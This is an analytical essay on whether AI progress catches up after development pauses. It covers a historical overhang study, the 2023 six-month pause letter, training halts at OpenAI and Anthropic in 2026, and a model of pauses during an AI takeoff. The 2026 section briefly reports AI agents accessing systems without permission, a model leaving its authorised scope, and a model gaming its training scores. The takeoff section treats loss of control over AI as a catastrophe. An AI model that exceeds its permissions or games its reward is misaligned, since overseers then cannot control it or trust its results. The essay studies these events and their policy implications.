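Several commenters thought Heninger had interpreted his evidence too negatively. One wanted the summary to say that he had examined the most similar cases and found one that barely matched and none that matched well. In reply to a similar complaint, Heninger said that the published examples look only somewhat like overhang, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like it.

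Those hundreds of graphs are weaker evidence than they seem. A technology that nobody halted cannot show catch-up after a halt, and one commenter argued that pauses of any kind are extremely rare in history. The study gives no count of the graphs that contain a pause with an outside cause. If none of 100 such pauses led to catch-up, the true rate of catch-up would very probably be below 3 percent, but if there were only three such pauses, a rate as high as 63 percent would still be consistent with the data at the 95 percent confidence level. The search also missed the Soviet rush of nuclear tests in 1961, so these collections can leave out a surge that followed a pause.

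Catch-up may also be too small to see in most technologies. Suppose a field's research capacity grows by 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of a healthy national economy, and a halt lasts five years without slowing that growth. Under the accumulated-research formula, work resumes only 16 percent faster than before, and a milestone that was ten years away still arrives 3.8 years late. On a graph of records, that would look like a pause followed by ordinary progress. If capacity doubled every year, as in Gan's scenario for AI, progress would resume 32 times as fast after the same halt, and the milestone would arrive about two weeks late. Catch-up could therefore be very large in AI even if there are almost no visible examples in history.

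A reader commenting at AI Impacts raised the related objection that many technologies may show no overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's point about demand answers only part of this, because a pause could slow chip improvements without stopping them. Another commenter argued that overhangs have already occurred within AI, where researchers have often set new records soon after a hardware upgrade by trying methods that the old hardware could not run. Those cases did not involve a pause, but they suggest that researchers can sometimes put new computing power to use quickly.

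Heninger concludes that overhang is plausible enough to worry about but should not be the default expectation, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His study is good evidence against assuming that every halted technology catches up to its old trend, but it is poor evidence for his forecast about AI because it contains few real pauses and none in a field whose inputs were growing nearly as fast as AI's.

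A better test would need more cases in which an input suddenly became cheap. One commenter suggested looking at how products changed when the patents on a key input expired. Even many such cases would mainly inform estimates for early pauses because, as another commenter pointed out, building faster planes does not automate the design of later ones.

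## The six-month training pause proposed in March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The pause would have been an early one, since humans still did almost all AI research.

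More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the AI companies did not pause. The Guardian (2023) reported in September that Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" between the companies. Because the pause never happened, nobody can observe how much of the delay would have remained after training resumed. Any estimate has to be based on how fast each input to AI was growing and how the pause would have affected that input.

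### What would have kept running

The letter asked laboratories to keep making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand, and said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there and that the request affected only a very small number of developers. It also suggested that a limit on the computation used in a training run could serve as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4".

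Such a limit would not have held capability at GPT-4's level. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that better algorithms can improve a model without taking it over a compute threshold. Companies could also have kept buying chips, raising money, testing ideas on smaller models and preparing data for their next large run. According to a March 2026 Epoch AI headline, final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on R&D compute. If that was also true in 2023, the letter would not have restricted most research computing.

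### The overhang objection and the reply

The blogger Scott Alexander set out the objection in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten post on a debate about pausing held later that year. He expected a six-month pause to slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to test new methods on. He didn't expect it to slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to build systems that used the six months of accumulated hardware progress, so improvement that would have been gradual would come in one jump. Alexander thought gradual progress was safer because developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones.

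Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against pausing in the same debate, considered longer halts. Most proposals left chip research alone, partly because chips have so many other uses that stopping it would be politically difficult. Belrose expected chip performance per dollar to keep doubling every two and a half years, which would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Ending the pause gradually would soften the jump, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure to lift it quickly would grow.

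*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that developers' demand drives growth in chips, investment and recruitment, so a pause would slow all three. It concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others kept growing as before. Engineers would also have missed six months of practice with large training runs.

### How fast each input grows

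The table gives recent estimates of yearly growth and converts each to six months by taking the square root. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) still uses the same central figure. The figure for chip performance per dollar comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The figures for the two companies' spending growth and for chips sold come from Epoch AI.

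| Input | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 2.2× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.14× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 1.7× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, in 2023 | 6× | 2.4× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
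| Algorithmic efficiency, usual estimate | 3× | 1.7× |

The algorithmic figure is the least certain. Published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only 1.3 in the fivefold annual growth of training compute. Developers must have obtained the remaining factor of about 3.8 by spending more or training for longer. That factor lies between the annual growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing, although those rates cover all computing, not just training.

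Over six months, better chips alone would have given developers 14 percent more compute for the same money, or 15 percent using Belrose's doubling time. Training compute normally grows by about 120 percent in six months, so the overhang after such a short pause would have depended mainly on whether companies kept increasing their budgets.

### Whether investment would have slowed

Epoch AI traces the sixfold growth of the 2023 chip boom to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which supports the essay's claim that demand for chips depends on what AI can do. But both products were already on sale when the letter appeared and would have stayed on sale during the pause. Much of the boom therefore came from demand that a training pause would not have removed.

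One commenter on the essay thought a pause would lead newcomers to invest more, because they could catch up with the leading laboratories' current knowledge and compete with them when the pause ended. The Future of Life Institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If it was right, newcomers would have had less reason to invest, though they would still have been closer to the leaders when training resumed.

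The letter's lack of a fixed end date, however, could have slowed investment. It asked for "at least" six months, and the institute acknowledged that building the oversight it wanted would take longer. Investors could not have been sure when large training runs would resume, and a company that might have to wait two years to train a larger model has less reason to order chips for it. If the pause had really ended in September 2023, though, most of the growth in investment would probably have continued. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so investors saw a great deal to gain from systems that did not yet exist.

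### Whether new ideas need large runs

Alexander's claim that a pause would hardly slow algorithmic progress assumes that researchers can find better methods on small models and that those methods still work on large ones. Researchers usually measure progress using a similar assumption, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) allowed for methods that save more at larger scales, but found the effect negligible in its data. It estimated that developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same performance.

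Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that factor came from. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. All the improvements they tested gave a combined factor of only 7.9 at small scale, compared with 21.7 if their effects had multiplied. Adding other researchers' estimates for data and methods they had not tested raised the factor to about 76, still far below 22,000.

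Another comparison, run at several scales, tested the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, against the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold saving in compute from switching to early Transformers. A further factor of 3.7 comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule published in 2022 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

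These two changes make up 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers would find it harder to recognise a method whose benefits appear only at large scale.

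The experiments support the direction of this effect better than its size. The largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable connections), and the figure of 352 is extrapolated to far larger systems, which makes it sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training and reasoning models. Its measure of progress also depends heavily on the older models used for comparison. One series of newer models improves by 63 percent a year against LSTMs but not at all against standard Transformers. A past rate of progress is therefore an unreliable guide to how many useful ideas would have accumulated in six months of 2023.

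Researchers may be able to discover a method at small scale even if it only helps at large scale. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. The researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/300 of the training budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023.

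About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, a model two generations older than GPT-4. The letter's ceiling was far higher, so it would have allowed more. Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which makes small runs look more productive than they were. But researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully. The compute behind a typical innovation was growing 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed ceiling would have become more restrictive the longer it lasted.

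*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. With compute fixed, they might have looked for, and found, more methods that help at the scale they had.

The same paper gives a simple formula for an extreme case of dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

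A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability equals T², so 2.2 times the compute gives about five times the capability. If A had risen above T during the pause, the first large run afterwards would have gained from both the extra chips and the algorithmic improvements that had been limited by compute. Dependence on scale therefore weakens catch-up if chip purchases stop growing, but it need not do so if chips keep accumulating.

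### How much of the six months would have remained

The calculation below compares a pause in which only large runs stop with one in which growth in investment stops too. It makes these assumptions:

- Every developer complies, and at least one was ready to begin a larger run when the pause started.
- Capability depends only on effective compute, and the milestone is any level that was due after the six months.
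- Without a pause, training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, so effective compute grows 15 times.
- Chip performance per dollar grows 1.3 times a year throughout. The remaining factor of 3.8 in training compute comes from spending.
- Where investment growth stops, spending stays level for six months, then grows at its old rate without making up the lost growth.
- Developers can use everything that has accumulated in their first new run, and all inputs then grow at their old rates.

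Measured on a logarithmic scale, spending supplies 49.7 percent of the normal growth in effective compute, algorithms 40.6 percent and cheaper computing the rest. If spending achieves a share x of its normal growth during the pause and algorithms achieve a share a, then

delay in months = 6 × [0.497 × (1 − x) + 0.406 × (1 − a)]

| Algorithmic progress during the pause | Delay if only large runs stop, in months | Share erased | Delay if investment growth stops too, in months | Share erased |
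|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 50% |
| Half pace | 1.2 | 80% | 4.2 | 30% |
| None | 2.4 | 59% | 5.4 | 10% |
| 88% of gains arrive only with more compute | 0 | 100% | 4.8 | 20% |

The last row applies the finding of Gundlach and colleagues by assuming that researchers can still discover new methods during the pause but get most of the benefit only when compute grows. If only large runs stop, the chips are available at the restart and researchers get the full benefit. If investment growth stops too, cheaper computing provides 16 percent of the usual growth in compute, so algorithmic progress is 26 percent of its usual amount.

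The proposed pause would have left investment and most research alone, so the top two rows for a halt to large runs seem the closest match. They suggest that developers would have made up 80 to 100 percent of the pause. The true share would probably have been somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out the practice that engineers gain from large runs and the time they need to bring new chips into use. It also leaves out Alexander's other doubt about the letter, that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway. If so, the pause would have delayed nothing and caused no jump.

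The results change considerably if algorithmic progress is much faster. At 60 times a year, the top of the published range, developers would still make up 76 percent of the pause if investment stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at full pace. If algorithms stopped improving, developers would make up only 28 percent, even with full investment. The amount made up would then depend more on how well researchers could improve algorithms without large training runs than on how many chips companies bought.

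The speed of progress after the restart would have depended on how quickly developers could use what had accumulated during the pause. If every input had kept growing at its full rate, the first new run could have had 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause, a jump equal to six months of normal progress. If developers had taken three months to return to the old trend, they would have made nine months of progress in that time, a resumption speed of 3. Taking six months would have lowered it to 2. If investment had stopped growing and most algorithmic gains had depended on scale, catching up over three months would have given a resumption speed of only 1.4.

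### Less useful or harmful

If developers later recover most of the progress lost during a pause, it delays AI by less than its length suggests. Alexander goes further and calls a six-month pause counterproductive, which is true only if the jump when training resumes does more harm than the remaining delay does good. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that we need specific reasons to believe this, because delay is the direct effect of a pause and the jump is a side effect.

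Those reasons would have to show that the harm from rushed progress outweighs the benefit of the remaining delay. Every month that developers make up is a month of progress that happens in a rush instead of gradually. In the half-pace case with only large runs stopped, the pause leaves 1.2 months of delay and compresses 4.8 months of progress. It is harmful overall if losing a month of gradual progress does more than a quarter as much harm as a month of delay does good. If investment growth stops and most algorithmic gains depend on scale, 4.8 months of delay remain and 1.2 months of progress are compressed. For the pause to be harmful overall in that case, losing a month of gradual progress would have to do about four times as much harm as a month of delay does good.

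If developers catch up completely after the pause, no delay remains, and any harm from the jump counts against the pause. The letter's supporters could still point to what people might have done during the six months. The Future of Life Institute mainly hoped competing companies would use the break to agree on safer ways to proceed, and such an agreement could have been valuable even if every later model had arrived on time.

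The compressed progress would also have come at a relatively harmless stage, between GPT-4 and the systems due half a year later. Alexander reports the view that safety research works better with more advanced models, so a pause should come just before AI becomes dangerous. On that view, researchers would have lost little by having less time with systems slightly better than GPT-4, and progress would have returned to its normal pace long before the most important period. The overhang objection is therefore a better reason to think that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little than that it would have been dangerous. Belrose's ten-year pause is a more serious case, because the jump after it could have carried developers past many levels at which they would otherwise have found and fixed faults.

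Some other objections do not depend on developers catching up afterward. Alexander warned that the most safety-conscious companies were the most likely to comply, so they would lose their lead in an unenforced pause. Belrose thought that researchers limited to existing models would fall back on theory, which had misled the field before such models existed. Daniel Filan, another participant, answered that some of the early theory had proved right. The lost lead and the return to theory would both do more harm if the pause held for its full length and developers never made up the time.

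## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Three years after the open letter, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training. Most of these halts followed incidents in which AI agents accessed computer systems without permission. Neither company has published the internal schedules that would show how much time it lost. But both have described how they restarted, which gives some indication of how quickly a laboratory could use what builds up during a longer pause.

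Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a part of post-training. A model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the task, its tools and its scoring system an environment.

| Company | Period in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a month from April | Changes to RL environments | Testing and repair of existing environments |
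| OpenAI | Two weeks, after the July incident | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments | Training outside those environments |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Security testing with AI agents |
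| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller-scale research |

### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed that, immediately after the July incident, the company had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

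It is unclear how long the largest run was delayed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the restart date, but not when OpenAI had meant to start or finish the run. In August the company had called the run "planned", so it may not have begun before the hold.

OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the model it launched as GPT-6 in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August. OpenAI had not made its release plans clear by then, so there is no public date to measure the delay from.

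The September halt covered more of OpenAI's work but lasted only 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access for training before the restart and disclosed the details on 23 October.

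During that halt, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release does not by itself halt research, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

### Anthropic's halts

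Anthropic's first slowdown came before the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped changing them for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them.

After July, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations and, briefly, its own. Those evaluations measure what a model can do, so stopping them probably slowed progress less than stopping RL did.

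Anthropic delayed pre-training because it had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, not in response to an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

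### Restarting in stages

Both companies resumed work gradually. OpenAI restored a limited way for its models to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Anthropic had resumed most RL by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring software.

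A laboratory that stops for safety reasons seems likely to restart over several weeks, because it has to clear each activity separately. The accumulated-research formula assumes that it restarts at full capacity on the first day. The September halt may have ended sooner because OpenAI had already built many of the necessary controls in August.

New safeguards can also keep slowing a laboratory after the restart. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If this applied to all research compute, the same work would need 20 percent more chips. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, that would keep a laboratory about 1.6 months behind its old trend for as long as the overhead lasted. Monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's compute, so the true figure is lower. But even if it covered a quarter, the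 lasting setback would be about 13 days, nearly as long as the two-week pause.

Some of the work done during a halt could speed up later training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its scoring. Fixing faulty environments before a run begins reduces such losses, though Anthropic has not estimated how much time its April repairs saved.

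The effect of staff moves is harder to assess. During the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pre-training or RL for safety work. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. In the autumn, dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. If they stay, Anthropic will have fewer people working on capabilities after January than it otherwise would. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

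Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, in the middle of its pre-training delay. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Halts of a few weeks are unlikely to have changed contracts that large.

### Signs of lost or recovered time

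Both companies say the halts set back their work. OpenAI wrote that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Companies that want credit for caution have reason to stress such setbacks, but Anthropic also told investors about the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October lists the delay among its risks. The commentary argues that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

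One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might not have lost any progress. It might have recently finished pre-training one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Small-scale research continued, which makes a partial version of this plausible. In that case, the pause would have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, even without catching up later.

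Release dates do not clearly show whether Anthropic caught up after the August pause. It published its safety report on Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gap shrank from about twelve weeks to about ten, but version numbers do not represent equal steps in capability. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release and spent the last few weeks in final checks. If so, the August pause could hardly have delayed it, and any effect would appear only in later models.

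It is also unclear how pausing affected OpenAI's releases. Customers liked GPT-6 even though OpenAI had paused part of its development, while GPT-6.2 had a mixed reception. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and people familiar with the matter largely blamed GPT-6.2 for the lack of growth. The model's weak debut might reflect training time lost in September, but the reports do not make that connection, and customers can dislike a model for reasons other than its capability.

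Broader measures of capability are too coarse to show the effect of halts this short. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, 17 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is close to the usual pace, and a half-point loss would be undetectable in it.

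METR measured progress inside Anthropic more directly, using company data and interviews with staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If the pace doubles steadily over a year, it rises by about 8 percent in any six weeks, with or without a pause. If capacity doubled every year, the accumulated-research formula would also have progress restart 8 percent faster after a complete six-week halt. Comparing the pace before and after such a halt is therefore not enough to distinguish catch-up from ordinary acceleration.

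### What would settle the question

To tell whether a company had made up any of the time lost in a pause, an outsider would need to know when the company had planned to finish each model, when it finished training, and how the model scored on tests that did not change. The company would have recovered nothing if every later model were late by the full length of the pause, but it would be catching up if each model were less late than the one before. With records of the compute used in each run, the outsider could check whether extra chips were the reason.

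The differences in delay would be small after OpenAI's two-week pause, even if all research had stopped. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because returns to extra compute diminish. A model due three months after the pause began would arrive 11.8 days late, compared with 14 if the laboratory recovered nothing. A model due after a year would arrive 7 days late. Release dates can easily move by more than that for other reasons. The real delays should also be smaller than these figures because other research continued during the pause.

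Anthropic's pre-training delay is a better test because it is longer and the company has named the month originally planned. For a complete six-week halt, the formula gives a delay of about 36 days for a model due three months after the halt began and 21 days for one due after a year. Pre-training could recover time sooner if Anthropic had more chips in January. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, a rate that would add about 20 percent in six weeks. A run planned to take twelve weeks could then finish in about ten, recovering two of the six weeks lost. No result was available in early December because the run had not begun. METR already has some access to Anthropic's internal data, so it is better placed than the public to compare the run with the original plan.

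### How a worldwide pause would differ

Rivals kept working during each company's halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the two companies' different approaches to slowing down could put them on different release timelines. A laboratory that pauses alone can study its rivals' new products when it restarts, and it has a commercial reason to hurry. A worldwide halt would leave no new rival products to study, but every laboratory would restart at once and compete for the same staff and chips.

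A company's lost lead is also different from a delay to AI as a whole. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Withholding a model lets competitors catch up even if its developer keeps training at full speed. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's problems in the autumn set OpenAI back about as much as Anthropic's delay set Anthropic back. If so, neither company lost ground to the other, although both may have progressed more slowly.

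These halts were also too short to test how chip makers, investors and staff would respond to a long pause. They are evidence about early pauses, because people still set the direction of research at both companies. Two of Anthropic's other measures would matter more once AI does most of the research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. This wait is a much shorter version of the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggests.

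## A twelve-month pause at different points of an 18-month takeoff

People still directed the research during the 2026 halts, so those halts are a poor guide to a pause that begins once AI does most of the research. The only estimates for that case come from models. Gan models the takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by about five months, and one that starts three months before the end delays it by more than ten. Whether either pause makes a catastrophe less likely depends mainly on what safety research achieves in the extra time.

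### Where the numbers come from

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1. Without a pause, the laboratory reaches 1 after 18 months. It uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Compute again doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, which alone makes research 2.8 times as fast by the end. By then, better models also make research ten times as fast for the same compute, so progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start. The laboratory therefore covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months.

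The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. In the same example, the chance of catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI, is 75 percent if nobody slows down. Gan stresses that these figures are judgments, not estimates, and the tenfold speedup is a further illustrative assumption. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give a much lower median risk of 5 to 10 percent. In published forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model, the median takeoff length ranges from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

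### The same jump from a faster pace

The delay formula for accumulated research applies unchanged because the tenfold speedup cancels out. The table compares twelve-month pauses that begin on three dates. Gan reports the 5.2-month delay, and the other results are new calculations from the same equations.

| | Pause from month 0 | Pause from month 12 | Pause from month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of development left when the pause begins | 18 | 6 | 3 |
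| Months from restart to the end | 11.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Delay at the end, in months | 5.2 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| Share erased | 56% | 23% | 12% |
| Resumption speed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pace just before the pause, percent of the scale per month | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Pace just after the restart, percent of the scale per month | 2.5 | 9.7 | 18.3 |
| Months spent in the upper half of the scale (2.9 without a pause) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

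The pace of progress doubles after a pause, whenever the pause begins. But the laboratory is already moving much faster at month 15 than at month 0, so it restarts more than seven times as fast after the later pause.

Catch-up also has less time to fade after a later pause. By the end of the period, a laboratory that paused at month 0 is moving 1.35 times as fast as it would have been at that level without a pause, compared with 1.84 times for one that paused at month 15. Pausing at month 15 gives researchers a year with a model about halfway up the scale, but only six or seven weeks with all stronger models.

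All three pauses begin at or after the Automated Coder, so even the one at month 0 is close to the boundary between an early and a late pause. The results also depend on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasted 36 months, a pause at its start would delay its end by only 2 months.

When one country pauses alone, its lead shrinks by more than the delay to the end of its takeoff, because the next level of capability arrives twelve months late whenever the pause begins. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so an American pause at month 0 could use up the whole lead even though the takeoff would end only five months late.

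### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with every gain in capability. At any moment,

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × exp(−S)

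h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this total comes from the state hazard and half from the step hazard, and that three quarters of it arises in the upper half of the capability scale.

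A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the laboratory still has to cover the same levels afterwards, so total step hazard does not change. State hazard continues during the pause because the laboratory keeps operating its current model. Progress is faster after the restart, so the laboratory spends less time at each later level and faces less state hazard there.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A pause then helps only if the hazard avoided after the restart exceeds the hazard added while waiting.

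| Pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard avoided after the restart | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −4.7 |
| Month 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −1.4 |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 |

The top row and the 7.7-point rise come from Gan, and the other figures are new calculations. The two kinds of hazard offset each other if the pause begins at month 12.8. Any later pause raises the risk because the laboratory spends a year operating a model that is already dangerous.

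A pause at month 0 helps here only because of catch-up, which is usually an argument against pausing. The benefit depends on later models being more dangerous to operate than earlier ones. If all were equally dangerous, a pause at any date would raise the risk by making the whole period longer. The starting probability matters less. If it were 10 percent instead of 75, a pause at month 0 would lower the risk by about 1.2 points and the break-even date would stay the same. With a 36-month takeoff, Gan finds that the risk falls by 2.3 points and the break-even date is month 30.

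### If faster progress is more dangerous

Gan's accounting of risk follows *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), which studies technology in general. The paper argues that faster development can lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology and partly because it becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. The revised version (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

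They also identify an exception, in a passage that the online essay *Strategy* (2026) reproduces. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition to new technology more dangerous. For AI, this would mean that a laboratory adds risk by advancing through the same levels faster, perhaps because it has less time to check each model before training the next.

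Gan acknowledges that this could reverse the result for a pause at month 0 but does not calculate by how much. If step hazard per month rises with the square of the pace, and the hazard at every level without a pause is unchanged, a laboratory that passes through a level twice as fast incurs twice the step hazard there. Under this assumption, new calculations show that a pause at month 0 raises the probability of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Pauses at months 12 and 15 raise it by 8.5 and 14.2 points.

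The result for a pause at month 0 changes sign when hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. None of these sources measures that exponent, so nobody can yet tell from the model whether catch-up after such a pause would be good or bad.

### The best date if safety research works

Productive safety research matters far more than any of these effects. Gan sets the productivity of this research using the AI Futures Project's example, in which careful regulation cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents the regulation as a twelve-month pause at month 0 with no growth in compute, then calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that fall. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The large benefits that follow therefore result from a judgment that regulation would work well, so they are not independent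 evidence that it would.

The value of a short pause depends on three quantities:

hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

At month 0, the safety knowledge gained each month (m) is 0.086, the hazard still ahead (A) is 1.386, and the monthly hazard of the current model (w) is 0.002, so a month of waiting saves mA − w, or about 0.117. Later, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is more dangerous to operate, so by month 15.9 a further month of waiting saves nothing. If the laboratory moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, waiting remains worthwhile until month 16.7. This calculation assumes that the laboratory returns to its original pace, so it leaves out catch-up.

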